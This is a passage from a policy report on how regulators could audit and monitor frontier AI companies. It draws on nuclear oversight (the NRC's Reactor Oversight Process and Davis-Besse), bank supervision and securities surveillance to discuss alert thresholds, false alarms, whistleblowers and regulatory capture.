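| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; written statements and some staff interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | The above, plus internal safety documents, samples of training and test logs, computing records and staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and hidden systems |
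| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, training data, detailed logs, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware samples and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

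In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and expected it to be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

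Audits at the two lower levels can detect mistakes and sloppy work but are much less likely to detect deliberate deception, which limits their value as a deterrent. If an AAL-1 audit has only a 0.5% chance of exposing a careful lie, even a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $5 million, half the gain in the earlier example. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations and can catch it choosing only favourable results, so AAL-2 is a more sensible minimum for a regulator that relies on reported scores. The US AI Safety Institute's whole 2024 budget would have paid for at most ten such audits, so companies would have to fund them through fees.

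Continuous data would be most useful for keeping audits up to date. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and its safety settings. Suppose an auditor certifies version 4.1 of a model, and the next week's telemetry shows that customers are using version 4.2. The regulator's software could immediately mark the certificate as out of date and request a review. Without continuous data, the regulator might rely for months on an audit of a model that customers no longer use.

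Some parts of a company need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. A regulator could use the weekly refusal share to decide when to send auditors back early, and the auditors could check whether the company calculates the share correctly.

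Deciding which changes are big enough to suspend a certificate is difficult because there is no agreed threshold for AI and companies change their systems constantly. If every small edit to a model's hidden instructions suspended its certificate, the certificate would almost never be valid. But a company could switch off a safety filter and keep its certificate if only a new model version triggered suspension.

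If a company refuses without good reason to show auditors what they ask for, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion. Like the penalty values that American power plants must report when their monitors are down, this is meant to stop a company from gaining by hiding a bad result.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who meet certain conditions won't face certain penalties. A regulator might offer one to companies that promptly report their own failures. The main objection is that it may excuse the conduct that companies report. Suppose a company saves $8 million by skipping a required safety test and then confesses. If confessing costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, the company loses $2 million overall, but with full immunity it keeps the $8 million.

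The protection should therefore depend on what the company reports. Full immunity makes sense for near misses and honest measurement errors, where the regulator mainly wants to learn. A company that reports a real violation should get a lower penalty but still pay more than it gained from the violation. One that knowingly hid a violation until outsiders were about to expose it should get little or no reduction. Kaplow and Shavell likewise argue that the reduction should shrink as the authorities gather evidence. A promise from the regulator should never stop victims from suing.

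Gailmard and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI incident reports. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events and could choose to report lesser harms. This would keep costs down and build trust, while very broad or vague duties could discourage reporting or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. Immunity fits the voluntary reports best, since companies must file the mandatory ones anyway.

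Auditors and outside researchers need a different kind of protection. An auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price falls after a critical report, and a researcher who tests a model's safeguards might lose access for breaking the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbour for good-faith testing but warn that it could leave nobody liable for harm that an audit should have prevented, so they would make it conditional on following good practice. They are also wary of proposals to protect developers from lawsuits in return for being audited, because companies could gain broad protection from a shallow audit.

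### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a lie that no sample of records would reveal. If ten people know that a metric is false and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The penalty needed to deter the $10 million lie would be about $25 million, even if the regulator did no inspections. Automation weakens this protection because fewer people handle the numbers. If only two engineers know about the code that alters the metric, the chance falls to just under 10% and the penalty needed rises above $100 million.

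Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees and, at the highest assurance level, bounties for revealing theft or computing power the company hasn't accounted for. The main objection to bounties is that they reward accusations from people who may see only part of the system. An engineer who notices the share of refusals drop after an edit to the grading code may have seen fraud or the correction of an old mistake. An employee might also copy users' conversations or model weights as proof. A regulator can reduce both risks by paying only when an investigation confirms the report, and by giving employees a secure way to say where the evidence is without removing it.

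Leniency for companies that report themselves can weaken employees' incentive to report. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes that reduce a company's penalties for self-reporting often also protect the employees who took part, while schemes for employees who report misconduct are rare. A manager who expects to be protected by the company's report has little reason to come forward alone. The regulator could instead give the largest benefit to whoever reports first, so that anyone hiding a false metric risks a colleague or the company reporting it before they do.

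### Executives who sign for the numbers

A fine of $50 million may not worry the executives of a very rich company, since shareholders pay it. Requiring an executive to certify safety metrics, as US law already does for financial reports, puts their own career and money at risk. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, one reason to threaten prison for concealment is that a harsher threat lets the regulator inspect less often, and if everyone confesses, nobody goes to prison. But inspectors make mistakes, so only a proven, deliberate lie could justify such a penalty.

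The main objection is that executives certify only what they know, which gives them a reason not to find out how often the grader fails. The certificate should therefore cover specific actions as well as the result. For example, the executive could confirm that outsiders had tested the grader that quarter, that the company had logged every evaluation run, and that the managers responsible for each metric had signed their own statements. Executives would find it much harder to claim they didn't know whether these things had happened.

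Evidence that signatures improve AI reporting is thin. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings, but those auditors were checking someone else's figures, not their own. A chief executive who had to sign weekly reports for every model would soon stop reading them, so a quarterly certificate covering all the weekly reports would probably get more attention.

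## What regulators do with the incoming data

Most figures that reach a regulator will need no action, but a few will need it quickly. The regulator needs a routine for identifying those few and enough staff to follow them up.

### From a number to a decision

Take a company whose classifier detects 3,000 harmful requests a week and whose model usually refuses 95% of them. Chance alone moves that share by about 0.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) from week to week. If the regulator sets its alert limits three standard deviations either side of the average, an ordinary week falls between 93.8% and 96.2%. One Monday the company reports 91%, and the figure goes through these steps:

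1. Software validates the record by checking its format, signature and arithmetic, and sends back anything faulty.
2. The software compares the figure with a fixed threshold and with the company's own history. In this example 91% is above the legal minimum of 90% but far below the company's usual range.
3. The software alerts an analyst and attaches anything that might explain the fall, such as a new model version, a gap in the logs or a similar fall at another company.
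4. The analyst looks for an innocent cause, such as a better classifier.
5. If the analyst finds none, the regulator asks the company for more data, such as a breakdown by language and a sample of the harmful replies.
6. If the answer is late or unconvincing, inspectors examine the original logs, regrade a sample and interview the engineers.
7. If the inspectors find a violation, the regulator orders a repair, restricts the product or imposes a fine.

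Most cases should end with the analyst or with the company's explanation, but a few shouldn't wait for either. For example, if a company reports that all its safeguards have stopped, someone at the regulator should phone the company at once.

The upper limit matters too, because a refusal share that jumps to 99% may mean the model has started refusing almost everything, or that the classifier now detects only the most blatant requests.

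### The false-alarm problem

Suppose ten companies each send 40 metrics a day, and all their systems are working normally. The regulator's software checks all 400 values and flags any that are more than three standard deviations from the average. If the metrics follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal values fall outside that limit, so the software raises about one false alarm a day (400 × 0.0027 ≈ 1.1). With a limit of two standard deviations, the proportion is 4.55%, and the software raises about 18 false alarms a day.

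If each alarm takes an analyst half a day, 18 alarms a day would occupy nine people full time, a quarter of the EU's 36-person AI enforcement unit. If a real fault occurs once every ten days, the analysts would work through about 180 false alarms for every real one and would probably start closing cases without reading them.

Wider limits take longer to reveal a real problem, though. The table shows how three rules perform when a fault shifts one metric by two standard deviations and the metric stays there.

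| Alert rule | False alarms per day | Average days to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One value beyond three standard deviations | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| One value beyond two standard deviations | 18 | 2 |
| Two values in a row beyond two standard deviations, on the same side | 0.4 | 6 |

The rule that needs two values in a row is about as fast as the three-deviation limit and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. But it can't detect a failure that lasts a single day, so a regulator should probably run both and accept about 1.5 false alarms a day.

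These calculations assume that metrics vary independently, which they often won't. An outage at a shared cloud provider could set off dozens of alarms in one morning, and the software should group them into one case. Traffic also differs at weekends, so it makes sense to compare each Sunday with earlier Sundays.

Rare events need different treatment. If a company averages one serious incident a month, a single incident on any day is more than three standard deviations above the daily average, so every incident would set off the alarm. That is fine for serious incidents because somebody should look at each one.

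### Four colours and a fixed response

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has combined self-reported metrics with fixed responses since April 2000 through its Reactor Oversight Process. The process runs quarterly and is separate from the emergency data link.

Before 2000, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officials graded each nuclear plant every one to two years, and senior managers put the worst plants on a public Watch List. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024) recounts that critics found the ratings subjective and the agency's regional offices inconsistent. Plants on the list usually shut down for a year or two, which could cost $250 million to $500 million. The industry's association proposed objective indicators with thresholds instead, and the NRC based much of the new process on that idea.

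Nuclear plant operators now calculate performance indicators and submit them every three months. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators, which cover areas such as emergency power, reactor coolant leaks and performance in drills. One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about 80% of a year, so it accounts for how long each reactor ran.

Each indicator gets one of four colours. Green means the plant is performing as expected. White means a result is outside the normal range but the plant still meets its safety objectives. Yellow means a small reduction in the safety margin, and red a significant one. Inspectors' findings get the same colours, according to how much each problem matters for safety.

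The colours feed into the action matrix, a table that fixes the regulator's response in advance. This simplified version follows the rules described in *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment* (Benner, Collins and colleagues, 2013).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee response | Everything is green | Routine inspections only; the company fixes minor problems |
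| Regulatory response | One or two white results | Inspects the company's analysis of the causes and its planned repairs |
| Degraded cornerstone | Two white results in one area of safety, or three across related areas | Makes a broader inspection |
| Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red result, several yellow ones, or long-lasting or widespread problems | Inspects widely, including the safety culture, and decides whether the plant may keep running |
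| Unacceptable performance | The NRC judges performance unacceptable | Shuts the reactor down |

The NRC now generally reserves fines for offences such as wilfully misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Under the old system, fines often came long after the violation and cost far less than the repairs. Extra inspections and the threat of a shutdown give a company a stronger reason to fix problems early.

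Routine inspections also verify that the operator's indicator figures are accurate, cover areas that have no indicator, and review how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems. At least two inspectors work permanently at each plant. Early in 2026, the baseline inspection programme called for 2,012 hours of inspection a year at a typical two-reactor site, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026).

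An AI regulator could copy this structure fairly easily. If a company's refusal share were rated white, the regulator might regrade a sample of replies. After a second white rating, it might send inspectors to examine the classifier. After a red rating, it might bar the company from releasing new models until it had repaired its safeguards. Companies would know the consequences beforehand, and officials would find it harder to be lenient with a company they favoured.

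### What the indicators showed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the steel. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says the cavity extended through more than six inches of steel to a thin inner lining that was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure.

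The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2004 that the Davis-Besse plant had received only green ratings, the best possible, from the start of the new process in April 2000 until workers found the corrosion.

The leakage data had contained a warning. Until mid-1998, the plant lost at most about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute through leaks it couldn't trace. The rate then rose, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the company repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, up to four times the old level. The NRC knew this but did not pursue it aggressively, because its limit was one gallon a minute. The company later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

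An alarm set at twice the plant's usual leakage would have gone off in 1999. Daily estimates were noisy and sometimes negative, so the alarm would have had to use an average over several weeks. The task force recommended graded action levels, under which the NRC would get more involved as untraced leakage rose.

An alarm might not have been enough, because the resident inspectors already knew about the leak and thought they understood it. They also knew of other symptoms. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Radiation monitor filters that normally lasted a month clogged within days, and some contained rust. The company made the cleaning part of routine maintenance. Each symptom had a plausible explanation, and the task force concluded that the NRC had failed to connect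 the symptoms.

Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. Engineers might restart a failing safety filter every few days until the job became routine, while the weekly share of refused requests stayed within its limits. A regulator could ask for a count of these manual repairs and set its software to raise an alert when several metrics are slightly unusual at once.

The oversight process made the problem harder to see. From 2000, inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, so they no longer covered the leakage. The good ratings also drew attention away from the plant. The regional office had unfilled posts and sent its staff to plants with known problems.

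The NRC answered that it depends on operators to tell the truth, and contended that the plant's owner had given it inaccurate and incomplete information (CBS News). GAO warned the agency against relying too heavily on operators' duty to be accurate, and wanted it to assess each plant's safety culture for early signs of decline. An NRC spokesman called such assessments too subjective to help, but according to GAO, the agency added safety culture to its oversight in July 2006.

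### Does the nuclear system work?

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, reviewed the first ten years of the process in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) and thought it had done more good than bad. At Palo Verde in Arizona, early white results led to extra inspections, which found more problems. The owner dismissed these problems as isolated events until the ratings fell further, then replaced the plant's senior managers and reversed the decline.

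UCS mainly criticises the indicators, citing a 2006 GAO finding that they were green more than 99% of the time. The ratings therefore depended almost entirely on inspectors' findings, of which inspectors had made more than 4,000 since 2001, according to GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed*. An indicator that is nearly always green could mean either that the industry is very safe or that the threshold is too lenient.

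UCS also suspects that staff shortages influence the ratings. In an average quarter, each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside the best column, which might be as many as a region's inspectors could handle. UCS calls this evidence circumstantial, and it is weak. Each region had between 21 and 32 reactors, so the share outside the best column was between 19% and 25% in every region. Ordinary differences between plants could produce that pattern. UCS also reports that insiders saw managers downgrade a finding to save inspectors' time, which is more troubling, but nobody outside the agency can check it.

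The paper's better argument is that a good rating at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant led to fewer inspections, which produced fewer findings, which kept the rating good. An AI regulator could avoid this loop by doing a minimum number of random checks on every company, however good its metrics look.

Benner and colleagues, six NRC employees who had not designed the process and were not running it, judged it effective in 2013. But they also found that some plants' ratings improved while their problems remained. On 37 occasions, a reactor moved to a better column and then fell back within a year. One reactor did so five times in six years. In most follow-up inspections, the NRC accepted repairs that the company had planned but not yet made. A regulator of AI companies should keep a case open until several weeks of new data show that the fix worked.

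The NRC has since decided it can inspect less. King reports that unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s, and that events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60%. The staff also considered replacing all the indicators but dropped the idea, partly because companies argued the agency already had the data it needed. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). At the typical site above, that would leave about 1,250 hours a year.

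The fall in shutdowns is good evidence because a shutdown is hard to hide or reinterpret. But Davis-Besse had a good record too, and inspectors will find less if they come less often. The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028.

### Staff who can ask for anything

Automated checks work on data that somebody has already defined, and nobody at the NRC had defined a metric for how often a plant cleaned its air coolers. This limitation is the main argument for dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team of officials follows one company all year and can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff.

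In the United States, the nuclear and financial industries have the fullest versions of this kind of oversight. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve also had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 in all. These supervisors concentrate on how a bank manages its risks. They typically ask how managers became comfortable with a decision, which no reporting schema has a field for, and they examine the underlying data when an answer seems inadequate.

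Several features of frontier AI make the same approach attractive. Companies can prepare for a fixed set of metrics, but not for every question an official might ask. The systems are hard to understand, and an official who has studied one company for a year will notice oddities that a visitor would miss. Some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use internally before release, and a check at release would be too late for those. Supervisors could read internal monitoring logs or rerun a surprising safety test. Peter Wills, who argued for AI supervision in a 2025 paper, would also let them delay, change or reverse a model's deployment.

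Such teams are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents could be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. Both seem true of frontier AI now. Assigning 15 to 20 supervisors to each of five developers would take 75 to 100 people, and the regulator could charge the companies for them, as financial regulators commonly do. If dozens of companies reached the frontier, the regulator would have to reserve full teams for the most important ones.

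Supervisors can still miss things because they depend on the company to select and explain its documents, and because managers can settle matters in unrecorded conversations. Letting outsiders access model weights also gives thieves another way to steal them, so work that requires this access should stay on the company's premises.

Continuous supervision relies on judgement, which puts it in some tension with the action matrix. The NRC adopted fixed thresholds because its officials' judgements had been inconsistent. A regulator can combine the two by treating the matrix as the minimum response. Supervisors could do more whenever they saw a reason, but would need a senior official's written approval to do less. The NRC already requires written reasons and senior approval for departures from its matrix.

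### Surveillance of securities trading

Stock markets produce far more data than any team of supervisors could read. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, collects automated trade reports and searches them for signs of manipulation.

One sign of market manipulation is a trader who places large buy orders, waits for the price to rise, sells, and then cancels the buy orders. Software can look for that sequence in everybody's records because each order lists its price, quantity, time and sender in a standard format. The buyer's firm, the seller's firm and the exchange also keep separate records of the same trade, so a false report from one is likely to conflict with the others.

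AI telemetry has fewer of these advantages. A program can count refusals or look for an agent that contacts hundreds of unfamiliar websites, but usually no second party has an independent record of whether a reply was dangerous. The volume of data also means that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A program that checked 100 million replies a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would give analysts 100 false alarms a day. This kind of surveillance therefore suits patterns that are easy to define, such as a burst of similar attacks from linked accounts, and supervisors have to look for the rest themselves.

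### Regulatory capture

Officials who work closely with a company may start to serve its interests instead of the public's, which is known as regulatory capture. An official who hopes for a well-paid job at the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who spends every week with its engineers may come to share their view of which risks matter. Continuous supervision makes both of these more likely, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret.

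Wills lists remedies from banking and nuclear power. Regulators can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait several years before they join a company they supervised, and have other agencies review their work. However, rotating supervisors loses some of the knowledge that justified a dedicated team.

Regulators can also examine the same question at every company at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that bank supervisors had studied each bank closely but missed the risks that banks created for one another, so supervisors began using these cross-company examinations more often. For AI, one team could spend a month comparing how all the developers grade refusals. A supervisor who had become too friendly with one developer would then have to explain any special treatment to colleagues.

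If the regulator's software permanently records every automated alert and how an official closed it, an outside reviewer can check whether one supervisor dismisses far more alerts than the others.

### Who sees the dashboard

The regulator's analysts need access to everything on the dashboard, and each company should be able to see its own data and correct errors. Deciding what to show the public is harder.

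The NRC publishes its indicators, its inspection findings and the data behind its colour ratings. It withholds the details of security indicators and findings because they could help an attacker. An AI company's figures could carry the same risk if they showed how often its model refuses harmful requests in the language where its safeguards are weakest.

Publication lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the companies. UCS could test its theory about staff shortages only because the NRC publishes which column each reactor is in. *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (Lochbaum, 2014), by a UCS engineer, used the same data to point out that all six of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors were outside the best column at once. That suggests a problem with the owner's management, which a reader looking at one reactor at a time could miss.

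It is less clear that the colours inform the public. Benner and colleagues heard that people found them confusing, and that the NRC's announcements of white findings caused alarm about plants that were safe overall. Companies also put a great deal of effort into contesting white findings, which took up engineers' and officials' time over fairly minor problems. Bad publicity may have contributed to this, but the reviewers partly blamed the matrix itself, under which a second white finding brought much heavier oversight.

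Colours also hide most of the differences between companies. For 2025, 90 of the 95 US reactors were in the top category and five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Much of the extra detail in a ranking would be due to chance. If two AI companies both truly refuse 95% of harmful requests and each detects 3,000 a week, their reported shares will differ by more than half a percentage point in over a third of weeks. A public league table would rank one company above the other because of that random difference, giving both a reason to adjust their classifiers.

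A quarterly page for each company would probably serve the public better. It could show the main metrics with their margins of error, what the regulator did in response, in plain words, and whether the company has fixed the problem. The regulator should also publish the legal limits, since companies have to know the rules. It could keep the exact settings of its trend alarms private, so that a company can't let a metric slip a little each month while staying just short of triggering an alarm.
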